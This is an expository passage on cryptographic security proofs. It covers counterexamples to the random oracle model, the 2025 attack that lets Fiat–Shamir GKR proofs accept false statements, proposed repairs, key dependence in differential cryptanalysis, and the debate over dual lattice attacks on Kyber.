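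1. A root-finding program receives a random number y and has to find its e-th root. It runs the forger's program and plays the part of the random oracle.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, the root-finder picks a random r and replies with r^e modulo N. This looks like any other random value, but the root-finder knows its root, r, and can use it to sign the message if the forger asks for a signature.
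3. For one query, chosen at random, the root-finder replies with y instead.
4. The forger eventually signs a message that it never asked the root-finder to sign. If this is the message from step 3, the signature is the e-th root of y.

If the forger makes a million queries, step 3 picks the right one about once in a million attempts, a success rate high enough to contradict the assumption about roots.

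The proof relies on the oracle in two ways. The forger has to query the oracle for every hash, so the root-finder sees each message, and the root-finder can choose the replies. With SHA-256, the forger would compute the hashes privately and get values that nobody can choose, so the proof does not apply to the scheme people use.

Bellare and Rogaway warned that such proofs do not guarantee the security of implementations. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) showed in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* that a scheme with such a proof can still have a structural flaw, which an attacker can exploit without any weakness in the particular hash function. Many cryptographers had believed that the proofs at least ruled out flaws of this kind.

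### A signature scheme that fails with every hash function

Canetti and colleagues fix a hash function f and imagine a machine that sends each message m to the oracle and reveals its secret if the reply equals f(m). If the oracle is random and its replies are 256 bits long, the machine reveals its secret with probability 2^−256 for each message. If f replaces the oracle, the machine reveals its secret every time.

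This example works only if the machine's designer knows f. Choosing the hash function at random from a large family after the machine is designed prevents this. A string s, called the seed, selects a function f_s from the family, and everyone learns s. The machine above is now safe, because its designer could not have known which function to build in.

Canetti and colleagues get around this by letting the attacker supply the missing information. They start with a secure signature scheme and add one instruction. Before signing a message m, the signer treats m as a seed, computes f_m(m), and compares the result with the oracle's reply to m. If they match, the signer outputs its secret key. Otherwise it signs as usual. With a random oracle, a match is again extremely unlikely. But when the real function f_s replaces the oracle, the attacker can ask for a signature on the message s. Both values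 are then f_s(s), so the signer outputs its secret key.

So every family of hash functions has a scheme that fails with it. Each scheme might still have some other family that works, so Canetti and colleagues construct a single scheme that fails with every family. The message now contains a program as well as a seed. The signer runs the program on the message and compares its output with the oracle's reply. When any hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can send that function's code as the program, so the two match.

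The remaining difficulty is running time. The signer must finish within a fixed polynomial number of steps, but whatever limit is chosen, some hash functions take longer to compute. The attacker therefore also sends a short proof that the program would produce the required output. Silvio Micali had shown how to construct such proofs using a random oracle, and the signer can check one much faster than it could run the program. The attacker only needs to prove a true statement, which the construction allows whatever function replaces the oracle.

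With a random oracle, the modified scheme is as secure as the original. Each message contains one prediction of the oracle's reply to that message, and the prediction is right with probability 2^−256. An attacker who tries 2^80 messages succeeds with probability at most 2^−176. As many as 2^9,744 of the 10,000-bit messages might contain correct predictions by luck, but the attacker has no efficient way to find one. The same idea works for encryption, where the attacker sends a specially prepared ciphertext and receives the decryption key.

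### Short descriptions and the order of quantifiers

Security with a random oracle does not in general imply security with a real hash function, because the attacker and the function are chosen in a different order. A proof in the random oracle model fixes the attacker's program first and then draws the oracle at random, so the program cannot contain useful information about the oracle. In practice, the hash function is fixed first, and the attacker can write a program that includes its code. Even if every attacker fails against almost every function, there may be no single function against which every attacker fails.

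This matters because a real hash function has a short description. The attack needs a message long enough to include the function's description, and no message could include a table of 2^264 random bits. Canetti and colleagues show that restricting the scheme to shorter messages does not fully avoid the problem. Even if the scheme accepts only inputs shorter than the seed, an attacker can still satisfy some rare relation between inputs and outputs, provided that an input and its output together are sufficiently longer than the seed. When the relation may involve several inputs and outputs, this condition applies to their total length.

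A function with a long enough description can behave exactly like a random oracle. If inputs have only 10 bits and outputs have 256, the seed can be a complete table of 262,144 random bits. For the input lengths that hash functions need, such a table would be impossibly large.

A shorter seed can protect against one particular relation. Canetti and colleagues describe a construction by Kobbi Nissim in which the seed is a list of random outputs. For each input x, the function returns the first output on the list that is not in the forbidden relation to x. Suppose inputs and outputs have 256 bits and at most half of the possible outputs are forbidden for each input. If the list has 384 outputs, the chance that some input has no permitted output on it is at most 2^256 · 2^−384, or 2^−128. The seed is then 98,304 bits long. So for each such relation there is a family of functions that avoids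 it, although no single family avoids every relation that a random oracle would.

### Whether contrived counterexamples matter

Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural". No engineer would write a signing program that checks whether a message contains the code of the scheme's hash function and, if so, prints the secret key. The three authors disagreed about what these schemes implied and published separate conclusions.

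Ran Canetti considers the random oracle model a bad abstraction, because a small change can turn almost any secure scheme into one that is equally secure in the model but has no secure implementation. He adds that proofs in the model lose one of the main advantages of modern cryptography, the guarantee that anyone who breaks a scheme can also solve the hard problem its proof is based on. With a random oracle, someone might break every implementation without learning anything about how to solve the problem.

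Oded Goldreich accepted the random oracle model only as a sanity check. If a scheme is insecure even with a random oracle, designers should reject it, but passing the test is no evidence that an implementation is secure. He thought people misunderstood proofs in the model so often that authors should leave them out of papers for now.

Shai Halevi wanted to know why the random oracle method had worked so well. He rejected pure luck as an explanation. Attacks might exist but be hard to find, though this becomes less likely the longer nobody finds one. Or the schemes in use might share some feature that makes them safe. Nobody had identified such a feature, and it would have to distinguish each ordinary scheme from its sabotaged version. Halevi still preferred to base standards on schemes with random oracle proofs rather than on schemes without them.

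Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have defended the random oracle model on the grounds that the counterexamples are contrived. In *The random oracle model* (2015), they argue that there is no evidence that the need for a random oracle in a protocol's security proof indicates a real-world weakness in the protocol. They also give examples in which cryptographers changed protocols to avoid random oracles in the proofs and introduced weaknesses that the originals did not have.

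This defence is about the schemes people use, while Canetti and colleagues refuted a claim about all schemes, so both can be right. But "contrived" has no precise definition, and a designer can't prove that a new scheme is free of whatever makes the counterexamples fail. In complexity theory, too, some early counterexamples looked artificial, and researchers found a natural one within a decade.

### Fiat–Shamir and Fischlin's transform

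Later counterexamples concerned general methods that cryptographers were already using. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to turn an interactive proof of identity into a signature scheme. In the interactive proof, the prover sends a first message, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A cheating prover who knew the challenge in advance could often prepare a suitable first message. In the signature scheme, the prover computes the challenge by hashing the first message together with the message to be signed, so changing the first message to suit the challenge produces a different challenge. If the hash function is a random oracle, repeated attempts do not help, because each new challenge is as unpredictable as one from an honest verifier.

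In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed a secure interactive protocol that the Fiat–Shamir transformation turns into a forgeable signature scheme, whichever real hash function is used. Ananth, Bhaskar and colleagues explain in *On the (In)security of Fischlin's Paradigm* that, after the transformation, the verifier's only role in the conversation is to evaluate the hash function, so anyone with the function's code has the verifier's complete program. In 2001, Boaz Barak had found techniques for building protocols that are secure against provers who can only exchange messages with the verifier, but insecure against provers who have its program. Goldwasser and Kalai needed further tools because Barak's techniques do not give a three-message protocol.

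Their protocol is still artificial, and it is secure only against cheats with limited computing power. This leaves open whether the Fiat–Shamir method is secure for protocols in which even a cheat with unlimited power would almost certainly fail. In these protocols, a cheat trying to prove a false statement could answer only a few of the possible challenges to each first message. The hash function therefore has to avoid only one particular relation between first messages and challenges, and the general impossibility result of Canetti and colleagues does not rule out such a function. Cryptographers have since built suitable hash functions for some specific protocols and proved the Fiat–Shamir versions secure without a random oracle.

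Marc Fischlin proposed a different transformation in 2005, which uses the hash function only for a final check. The prover runs several copies of the interactive protocol. In each copy, it tries one challenge after another until the hash of the first messages, the copy's number, the challenge and the answer ends in a fixed number of zero bits. If the hash must end in ten zeros, an honest prover needs about 1,024 attempts per copy. A cheating prover can answer only one challenge in each copy, so the chance that 13 copies all pass is about 2^−130. If any copy fails, the cheating prover has to change a first message and start all the copies again.

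Fischlin expected that Goldwasser and Kalai's attack would not carry over, because the hash function played no part in the protocol's own messages. Ananth and colleagues connected the hash function to the protocol another way, by adding a second way to pass the interactive protocol, in which the prover includes the code of a hash function in the first message. The verifier then accepts only one challenge, the first for which this function gives the required zeros. This is harmless in the interactive version, because a random challenge is unlikely to be the right one. But if the prover includes the code of the hash function that Fischlin's method uses, the one acceptable challenge also passes the final check.

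This attack requires fixing a limit on the hash function's running time before designing the protocol. The limit can be high enough to include all the usual hash functions, but a slower function might still be safe for that protocol. Ananth and colleagues also assume that the prover and verifier share some public parameters. Without these, their attack works only against hash functions with pseudorandom outputs. Their result rules out using one standard hash function for every protocol, but leaves open whether each protocol has some hash function that is safe for it.

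### What the model is still good for

A proof in the random oracle model rules out every attack that uses the hash function only as a source of unpredictable values, including many that would otherwise be easy. For example, if the signer in the RSA scheme took the root of the message itself instead of its hash, anyone could multiply the signatures on two messages to get a valid signature on their product. Hashing prevents this, and the proof shows that no similar trick works unless it exploits some property of the particular hash function. The hash function's design can also introduce such properties, even when the scheme that uses it is ordinary.

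In 2025, designers of proof systems for blockchains still usually described an interactive protocol, applied the Fiat–Shamir method, and justified that step with the random oracle model. These systems let someone prove that a program ran correctly, and a cheating prover may also be able to choose the program.

Some proof systems are recursive, meaning that they prove that an earlier proof passed verification. The program that checks the earlier proof must include the hash function's code. A random oracle has no code, so this program cannot exist in the random oracle model, and the usual security proof does not cover it. Recursive systems need programs that contain their own hash function for ordinary use, although such programs had seemed to belong only in artificial counterexamples. In 2025, three cryptographers used a program of this kind to make a standard proof system accept false statements.

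## The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir proofs

The older counterexamples to the random oracle method were artificial, and a lecturer in a 2023 MIT OpenCourseWare course said that nobody had yet found a natural one. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) then presented an attack on a standard proof system that blockchain companies were using. The attack works whichever hash function the system uses, provided that a cheating prover can choose the program that the proof is about.

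### Checking a computation with random challenges

Blockchains are slow, so outside computers do most of their computations. These computers cannot be trusted, so each result has to come with a proof that is much quicker to check than the computation is to repeat.

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares such a proof to homework. A student hands in 100 answers in locked boxes, and the professor then opens 10 at random. If half of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 10 are right is about 1 in 1,700. But if only one answer is wrong, the professor will miss it 90% of the time. Real proof systems therefore encode the computation so that even one error shows up almost everywhere the verifier might look.

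The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, does this with polynomials. It represents a program as a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications. The prover announces the circuit, a public input and the claimed output. In the version used in practice, the prover also commits to a secret input by publishing a short string that fixes the input without revealing it.

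Suppose the true output is the pair (3, 8) and the prover claims (9, 12). The protocol turns each pair into a line that takes the first value at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. The lines are 3 + 5X and 9 + 3X, which meet only at X = 3. The verifier picks X at random from 2^128 possible values and asks about the value there, so the false claim agrees with the truth with probability 2^−128. Longer outputs need polynomials in more variables, but a false claim still agrees with the truth at only a tiny fraction of points.

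The verifier doesn't know the true output, so it works backwards through the circuit. Exchanges like the earlier one for counting a formula's solutions reduce each claim about a layer to a claim about a random point in the layer before it. The last claim is about the inputs, and the verifier can check it directly.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

A transcript of this conversation would not convince anyone else, because the prover and verifier might have agreed on the challenges in advance. The Fiat–Shamir transform, which the previous section described for signatures, solves this by replacing the verifier with a hash function. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything sent so far, together with a short fingerprint of the circuit. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and check the answers.

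David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is secure if the hash function is a random oracle. For a protocol like GKR, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a false statement and whatever the prover has sent so far. Only a small fraction of the possible next challenges, say 2^−128, are bad, meaning that they would let the prover get away with the lie.
2. The oracle draws a new random challenge for each new conversation, so each attempt produces a bad one with probability at most 2^−128.
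3. A cheat who makes 2^80 attempts therefore succeeds with probability at most 2^−48.

The proof relies on the hash function being random only in step 2, which assumes that the challenge is independent of which challenges are bad. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) trace this independence to the order of choices discussed in the previous section. The proof fixes the circuit before it introduces the oracle, but a real circuit can include the hash function.

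### A circuit that computes its own challenge

Khovratovich and colleagues use a circuit that computes the challenge the verifier will issue and adjusts its true output accordingly. In the example with two lines, the lines would then cross at exactly the point the verifier is about to check, so the prover's false claim about the output leads to a true claim about that point. The prover can answer every later question honestly, and the verifier accepts the proof.

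The circuit computes the challenge from its inputs, so it doesn't need to contain it. Writing the challenge into the circuit would change the circuit's fingerprint, and therefore the challenge, which depends on that fingerprint. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green, compares this problem to a time traveller killing their own grandfather.

The attack applies to circuits with enough successive layers to compute both the hash function and the commitment to the secret input, plus a few more. It requires no weakness in the hash function. The same circuits are harmless in the interactive protocol, because no circuit can compute a random challenge that the verifier hasn't chosen yet.

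Khovratovich and colleagues also extend the attack beyond such odd circuits, about which a false statement would be of little use to a thief. They show that, for any circuit in the class GKR handles and any output, there is a second circuit that computes exactly the same function and for which a cheat can prove that output. For example, a program that grades homework has a counterpart that gives every set of answers the same grade as the original does, but lets a student with wrong answers prove that the program accepted them.

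Testing the second program would not reveal a problem, because all its outputs are correct. Any guarantee of security must therefore depend on how a circuit is written as well as on what it computes. The random oracle proof covers every circuit that the protocol accepts, however it is written.

One might hope to stop the attack by banning circuits that include the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch two further attacks to show that this is not enough. Both use a general-purpose circuit that someone could have written without knowing the hash function, and the cheat supplies the missing code as part of the secret input. Each has limitations:

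- In one attack, the circuit simulates a general-purpose computer. This works against any hash function and commitment scheme that the circuit has enough time to run, but the circuit has to be so deep that the attack is less practical.
- In the other, the circuit evaluates smaller circuits. This is more efficient, but it needs a commitment scheme in which the commitment to the whole input is a simple combination of the commitments to its parts. Khovratovich and colleagues could not directly attack systems that use FRI, a popular method based on hash functions, although they say that many of these systems bundle several commitments together in a way that makes the attack possible.

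### Whether a contrived circuit is a practical threat

The work began in October 2024, when the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked Ron Rothblum to review a draft announcement for a competition. The foundation planned to offer a reward for breaking Fiat–Shamir in any proof system the attacker chose, with Poseidon as the hash function. According to Quanta Magazine, Rothblum objected that cryptographers had known for decades about contrived protocols that fail with every hash function, and was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of them.

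Commentators accept the theorem but disagree about whether an attacker could get anyone to rely on a malicious circuit. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical break from it. He thinks it extends a known problem to situations that are "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)", and that extending it to natural situations would be a completely different matter. Justin Thaler, a cryptographer at Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Quanta that people are unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious code, because other programs would probably be more efficient.

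Khovratovich and colleagues find their result "very concerning". They note that Fiat and Shamir's method was first used for a few specific identification schemes, while modern systems apply it to proofs about arbitrary computations. Green argues in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* that engineers could ignore the earlier counterexamples by refusing to deploy protocols with obviously suspicious code. He adds that this defence is weaker if the protocol is sound but its users supply the programs, because one of those programs could be malicious.

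Green calls the attack "wildly contrived" and is unsure how much it matters. At best, developers would have to check their programs for one more kind of backdoor, and a backdoor would harm only the application that contained it. It would be worse if attackers could hide the backdoor from every reviewer. Recursive proofs make this more worrying, because a reviewer may not have the code of every program in the chain. In the worst case, one malicious program could undermine the proofs of honest programs combined with it, although Green doubts that this is possible.

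Ran Canetti, who helped construct the 1998 counterexamples, told Quanta that the attack is probably serious. Programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and an attacker might insert a malicious version during such a change. Eylon Yogev believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

Schneier and Thaler's view is most convincing for systems in which a few experts write and review every circuit, and less convincing for systems that accept programs from the public. Reviewers of recursive systems also cannot treat the hash function's presence in a circuit as a warning sign, because legitimate circuits need it too.

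Thaler was more worried in the short term about mistakes in implementing Fiat–Shamir. The transform is secure only if each challenge depends on everything the prover has sent before it. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes a deployed verifier that was vulnerable to attack because it computed its final challenge incorrectly. A common specification could help prevent such errors. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026) is a draft specification for encoding messages for the hash function and turning its output into challenges.

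### Repairs to the transform

The simplest countermeasure is to make sure the circuit cannot compute the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest using a deeper hash function, or making the circuit shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. They do not know whether this makes the protocol secure. They told the company Polyhedra about the attack before publishing it, and Polyhedra quickly used their suggestion to patch its proof system, Expander.

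Arnon and Yogev consider this restriction highly impractical, because engineers design hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large computations. It also rules out recursive proofs that use the same hash function at every level. Arnon and Yogev instead propose adding a puzzle. The prover hashes the conversation to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the conversation together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the circuit can do, so the circuit cannot compute its own challenge. The verifier can check the solution quickly.

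The puzzle must be harder to shortcut than Bitcoin's, which anyone can solve instantly with a lucky guess. The method does not involve inspecting circuits, so it also works if an attacker has disguised the malicious code.

To support their proposal, Arnon and Yogev changed the random model so that the circuit can also query the hash function, which is still a random oracle. The ordinary Fiat–Shamir transform is insecure in this model, so the model includes the structure that the usual one leaves out. They proved that their version of the transform is secure in the new model for suitable three-message protocols. GKR has many more messages, and they left longer protocols for later work. They also warn that a real hash function might have weaknesses that their model does not capture.

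The problem extends beyond GKR. Many proof systems start from equations that describe the computation, and often a program generates these equations. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) shows that if the generating process is powerful enough, a cheat who controls the program can again prove false statements. The attack works on variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora. More generally, it works whenever a cheat can prepare a passing conversation before the statement is final.

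Fenzi also proves that a small change removes this weakness. The first challenge comes from a hash of the generated equations instead of a hash of the program. The system is then as secure as it would be if no program had generated the equations. The proof does not establish whether that simpler system is secure with a real hash function.

### Hash functions with a proved property

The security proofs from the previous section that avoid the random oracle require the hash function to have only one specific property, rather than to behave randomly in every respect. Cryptographers can prove that a particular hash function has this property.

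The property is correlation intractability, which *Provable Instantiations of Correlation Intractability and the Fiat-Shamir Heuristic* defines as the infeasibility of finding inputs and outputs of the hash function that are related in some way specified in advance. For Fiat–Shamir, the input is the conversation so far, and the relation is that the output is a bad challenge for it. If no efficient program can find such an input, no efficient cheating prover can prove a false statement.

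This suits the protocols described earlier in which even a cheat with unlimited computing power could answer only a few challenges. In other protocols, nearly every challenge may have a passing answer, and they are secure only because such answers are hard to find. Nearly every challenge is then bad, so no hash function could avoid them all.

Canetti, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fiat-Shamir*, gave explicit hash functions for several protocols. One result provides non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP. These are single messages that convince the verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Their security follows from either of two assumptions:

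- Learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is almost as hard as it could possibly be.
- There is a fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows computation on encrypted data, that remains secure when it encrypts its own secret key.

The same work showed that a classic zero-knowledge protocol stops being zero-knowledge when the prover runs many copies at once. A dishonest verifier can use the hash function to choose its challenges and end up with a proof that convinces other people.

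Jawale, Kalai and colleagues proved in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE* that Fiat–Shamir is secure for the original GKR protocol with a suitable hash function, under a strong form of the learning with errors assumption. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2022) did the same for a variant of GKR under an assumption about the Diffie–Hellman problem, which underlies many older encryption systems. These results do not conflict with the 2025 attack because they cover computations with no secret input, on circuits that a simple fixed procedure generates, while the attack is on the version in which the prover commits to a secret input and can choose the circuit.

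Secret inputs are harder to handle. *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) studies Silvio Micali's construction of short proofs, which allows such inputs. With some commitment schemes, this construction is insecure whatever hash function is used. Guan and Yogev show that, under the learning with errors assumption, a special kind of commitment makes it secure against a cheating prover who must choose the false statement before learning the hash function. If their assumptions hold, no attack by such a prover can break every version of Micali's construction, but so far they can build the special commitment only from strong assumptions.

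A hash function does not always need to look random. In *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, Chen, Lombardi and colleagues proved that one identification scheme stays secure on randomly chosen instances even when the "hash function" only writes numbers in binary, because the protocol alone makes cheating hard. They also analysed a version of the widely used Schnorr signatures for short messages, in which the hash function adds three numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime. That proof relies on a different random model, in which the elements of an algebraic group have random labels. They used this model for two schemes and found that one of them can be attacked when a real group replaces the random one. They also identified protocols that do need a cryptographic hash function.

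According to Arnon and Yogev, the hash functions with proofs are often too slow for practical use. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on proving that a machine-learning model produced a given result, calls GKR with Fiat–Shamir standard in such systems and justifies it by the random oracle model. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a partly computer-checked security proof for a GKR-based system, but only for the interactive protocol. Because of the 2025 attack, it makes no claim about the Fiat–Shamir version that the system runs.

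## Independence and missing structure in cryptanalysis

Most of the systems that protect internet traffic have not been proven hard to break. Cryptographers judge them by estimating the resources the best known attack would need, and these estimates often rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that the steps of an attack succeed independently, so that their probabilities multiply. When the steps are dependent, the attack often works less well than its designers expected. The second is that the system has no exploitable structure beyond what known attacks use, and a system that does have such structure is weaker than its designers thought.

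### Multiplying probabilities round by round

A block cipher encrypts a block of fixed size, often 64 or 128 bits, under a secret key. It repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, and each round mixes in a subkey derived from the key. Differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced around 1990, compares the encryptions of two blocks that differ in chosen bits. The attacker doesn't know the subkeys, but adding the same subkey to both blocks leaves their difference unchanged. The attacker can therefore predict something about the difference without knowing anything about the blocks.

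A differential characteristic is a list of differences, one before the first round and one after each round. The probability of a round is the proportion of blocks for which the listed input difference produces the listed output difference. Cryptographers multiply the round probabilities to get the probability of the whole characteristic. If each of ten rounds has probability 2^−5, the product is 2^−50, and about one pair of blocks in 2^50 should follow the characteristic. With a random permutation of 64-bit blocks, a given output difference turns up about once in 2^64 pairs. An attacker who can encrypt a few times 2^50 pairs should therefore be able to tell the cipher from a random permutation, which is usually the first step towards finding the key.

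Peyrin and Tan (2022), in *Mind Your Path*, set out the assumptions behind this multiplication. The product exactly equals the average probability over all keys if the subkeys are random and independent and the cipher meets a technical condition that makes the differences a Markov chain, meaning that each round's probabilities depend only on the difference that enters it. In real ciphers a single key determines all the subkeys, so they are not independent. The attacker also faces one particular key, so a second assumption is needed, the hypothesis of stochastic equivalence, under which the probability for almost every key is roughly the average.

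A small example shows how both can fail. Suppose the first round follows the characteristic only if a certain bit of its output is 0, and the second only if the same bit is 1 after the cipher adds a key bit to it. Each condition holds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives 1/4. But if the key bit is 0, the two conditions contradict each other and the characteristic never occurs. If the key bit is 1, the first condition implies the second and the probability is 1/2. The calculated 1/4 is the correct average over keys, but no individual key gives that probability.

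Now suppose two later rounds use the same key bit and need it to be 0. The product for all four rounds is 1/16, but no key satisfies both requirements, so the true probability is 0.

### Published characteristics that cannot occur

In 2012, Gaëtan Leurent found such contradictions in ARX designs, which are ciphers and hash functions built from additions, rotations and bitwise XOR. Carries in an addition link neighbouring bits, so conditions that look separate can conflict. Leurent's *Analysis of Differential Attacks in ARX Constructions* tracks conditions on several bits at once and shows that several published attacks were invalid because nothing could satisfy their characteristics. Leurent's 2013 slides, *The ARX Toolkit*, list earlier reports of similar problems with the cipher SHACAL and the hash functions HAVAL and SHA-256. Some of these concerned boomerang attacks, which join two characteristics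 that each cover part of the computation and can be incompatible even if each is possible on its own.

Peyrin and Tan checked 58 characteristics from eight articles on SKINNY and GIFT, two families of ciphers for small devices. Such ciphers mix their bits lightly and derive their subkeys in a simple way, which makes dependence between rounds more likely. Of the 43 characteristics for SKINNY, 21 were impossible, and only one worked for at least half of all keys. Of the 15 for GIFT, one was impossible and five worked for at least half of the keys. Some of their results were:

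| Cipher and number of rounds | Published probability | Keys for which it can occur | Probability for those keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKINNY-64, 64-bit key, 7 rounds | 2^−52 | 1 in 64 | 2^−46 |
| SKINNY-64, 64-bit key, 10 rounds | 2^−46 | None | – |
| SKINNY-64, 128-bit key, 13 rounds | 2^−55 | 1 in 16 | 2^−51 |
| GIFT-64, 12 rounds | 2^−60 | All | 2^−60 |
| GIFT-128, 18 rounds | 2^−109 | None | – |

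In the first and third rows, the published figure is the correct average over keys, like the 1/4 in the small example. An attack based on the 7-round characteristic would work against only one key in 64, and against those keys it would need 1/64 as many pairs as its designers thought. The impossible characteristic for GIFT-128 comes from a conflict between rounds that exists for every choice of subkeys.

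The usual calculation can overestimate or underestimate a characteristic's probability. For the cipher XTEA, it gave two ten-round characteristics probabilities of 2^−58 and 2^−56. The first is impossible, and the second has probability 2^−49, which is 128 times the calculated value. A search program that ranks characteristics by the product of their probabilities cannot rule out the impossible ones. Peyrin and Tan show how to add the missing constraints to such a program, and argue that anyone who publishes a characteristic should check whether it depends on the key.

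Cryptographers used to expect these effects to fade after a few rounds. *Understanding Unexpected Fixed-Key Differential Behaviours* (2025) notes that researchers have recently found several counterexamples. It also cites the known result that the probability of every two-round characteristic of AES, the most widely used block cipher, depends strongly on the key.

### The dual attack on lattice encryption

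An independence assumption led to a longer dispute over Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, selected Kyber in 2022 and later standardized it as ML-KEM. Its security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy linear equations that some of the Fiat–Shamir security proofs also rely on.

This problem can be restated in terms of a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The attacker gets a target point close to one of the grid points and has to find that grid point. A dual vector is a vector whose inner product with every grid point is a whole number. If a dual vector is short and the target is close to the grid, their inner product will be close to a whole number too. The dual attack uses this as a test:

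1. Collect N short dual vectors. A standard algorithm, called a sieve, produces about (4/3)^(n/2) of them in n dimensions.
2. Guess part of the secret. Each guess gives a different target. The right guess gives one close to the grid, and the wrong guesses give targets that look random.
3. For each target t, add up cos(2π⟨t, w⟩) over all the dual vectors w, where ⟨t, w⟩ is the inner product. Each term is near 1 if the inner product is near a whole number, and averages 0 if the target is random.
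4. Choose the guess with the highest total.

To estimate how often this works, cryptographers assumed that the N terms for a given target are independent. The total for a wrong guess then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance N/2. The total for the right guess has about the same variance but a mean of N·ε, where ε is a small number that depends on how short the dual vectors are and how close the target is. Under this assumption, the right guess should have the largest total among T guesses if ln T is at most N·ε².

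Qian Guo and Thomas Johansson used such an analysis in 2021 to claim improved attacks on several candidates for NIST's standards. In April 2022, MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, announced a further improvement. According to its *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, this brought Kyber, Saber and Dilithium below the required level of security. Until then cryptographers had generally considered dual attacks less practical than primal attacks, which search the lattice directly.

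### Wrong guesses closer than the right one

In 2023, Ducas and Pulles tested the independence assumption in *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors even Work?* and found that one of its other consequences contradicts a theorem. Let d be the typical distance from a random point to the nearest grid point. The assumption implies that the attack can usually distinguish random points from targets placed at distance 1.1d from a grid point. But by the theorem, when this distance exceeds d by any fixed factor, the targets are statistically almost identical to random points, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however long it runs.

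The attacks on Kyber use closer targets, so that theorem does not apply to them, but the number of guesses is a problem. Guo and Johansson's attack on Kyber-512, the smallest version, works in 396 dimensions and considers about 2^134 guesses. The condition on ln T puts the right target about 0.84d from the grid. A random point is within r·d of the grid with probability about r^n, which here is 0.84^396, or roughly 2^−99. So about 2^35 wrong guesses (tens of billions) should lie closer to the grid than the right one. Closer targets are supposed to score higher, yet in the analysis the right guess outscores all of them.

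This second argument also relies on heuristics, including the rule r^n, though cryptographers have tested these far more thoroughly. It treats the wrong targets as independent of one another. Ducas and Pulles say it therefore does not formally disprove the claimed attacks. But it does invalidate the reasoning behind them, and Ducas and Pulles presumed the claims were wrong.

Their experiments in smaller dimensions found two separate errors. For wrong guesses, the totals followed the predicted normal curve until the very highest scores, which were much too common. These are the random targets that happen to fall near the grid, and seeing them took 2^45 samples in each dimension. The totals for right guesses had a variance that was far too large:

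| Dimensions | Average score of the right guess | Predicted standard deviation | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 | 12 | 20 |
| 60 | 224 | 50 | 148 |
| 90 | 4,341 | 434 | 3,313 |

In 90 dimensions, the right guess should score about ten standard deviations above zero, but it actually scores only 1.3 above. The average score is still close to the prediction because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent, so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

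The dependence comes from relations between the dual vectors. Suppose that w₃ = w₁ + w₂, and that the inner products of a target with w₁ and w₂ are each 0.05 above a whole number. The inner product with w₃ is then 0.10 above a whole number, so the third term is high because the first two are. If w₃ = 5w₁ + 7w₂ instead, the inner product with w₃ is 0.60 above a whole number, and the third term is negative. Ducas and Pulles found that the short relation severely changed the distribution of the total, while the longer one had little effect. A sieve returns the shortest dual vectors, and a constant fraction of them belong to triples with a relation as short as w₃ = w₁ + w₂.

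### The state of the dispute in 2026

The repair follows Tao's "advanced heuristic", which is to account for the known cause of a correlation and then presume independence. Ducas and Pulles (2026), in *Accurate Score Prediction for Dual-Sieve Attacks*, identify the cause as the target's distance from the grid. Moving a target further away increases all its inner products together. For each distance, they treat the terms as independent and calculate the distribution of the total, then average over distances. The predictions agree closely with their experiments, including the excess of high scores among wrong guesses. Ducas and Pulles leave for future work exactly how much computation the best dual attack requires.

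Other researchers have tried to calculate the dependence directly. Bashiri and Wiemers (2025) estimated the variance in *On the independence heuristic in the dual attack*, but Li and Zheng (2026) report in *Unified Dual Attack Analyses* that this estimate does poorly in medium to high dimensions. Li and Zheng instead estimate the correlation between each pair of terms from the angle between the two dual vectors.

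MATZOV's estimate of the work needed to break Kyber turned out to be more accurate than the argument for it. Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues describe a different dual attack and analyse it without the flawed assumption in *Assessing the Impact of a Variant of MATZOV's Dual Attack on Kyber*, first posted in 2022 and published in 2025. They estimate that it breaks the three versions of Kyber with 3.5, 11.9 and 12.3 bits less work than NIST's requirements of 143, 207 and 272 bits. (An attack that takes 143 bits of work needs 2^143 operations, so each bit less halves the work.) These estimates match or are slightly lower than MATZOV's.

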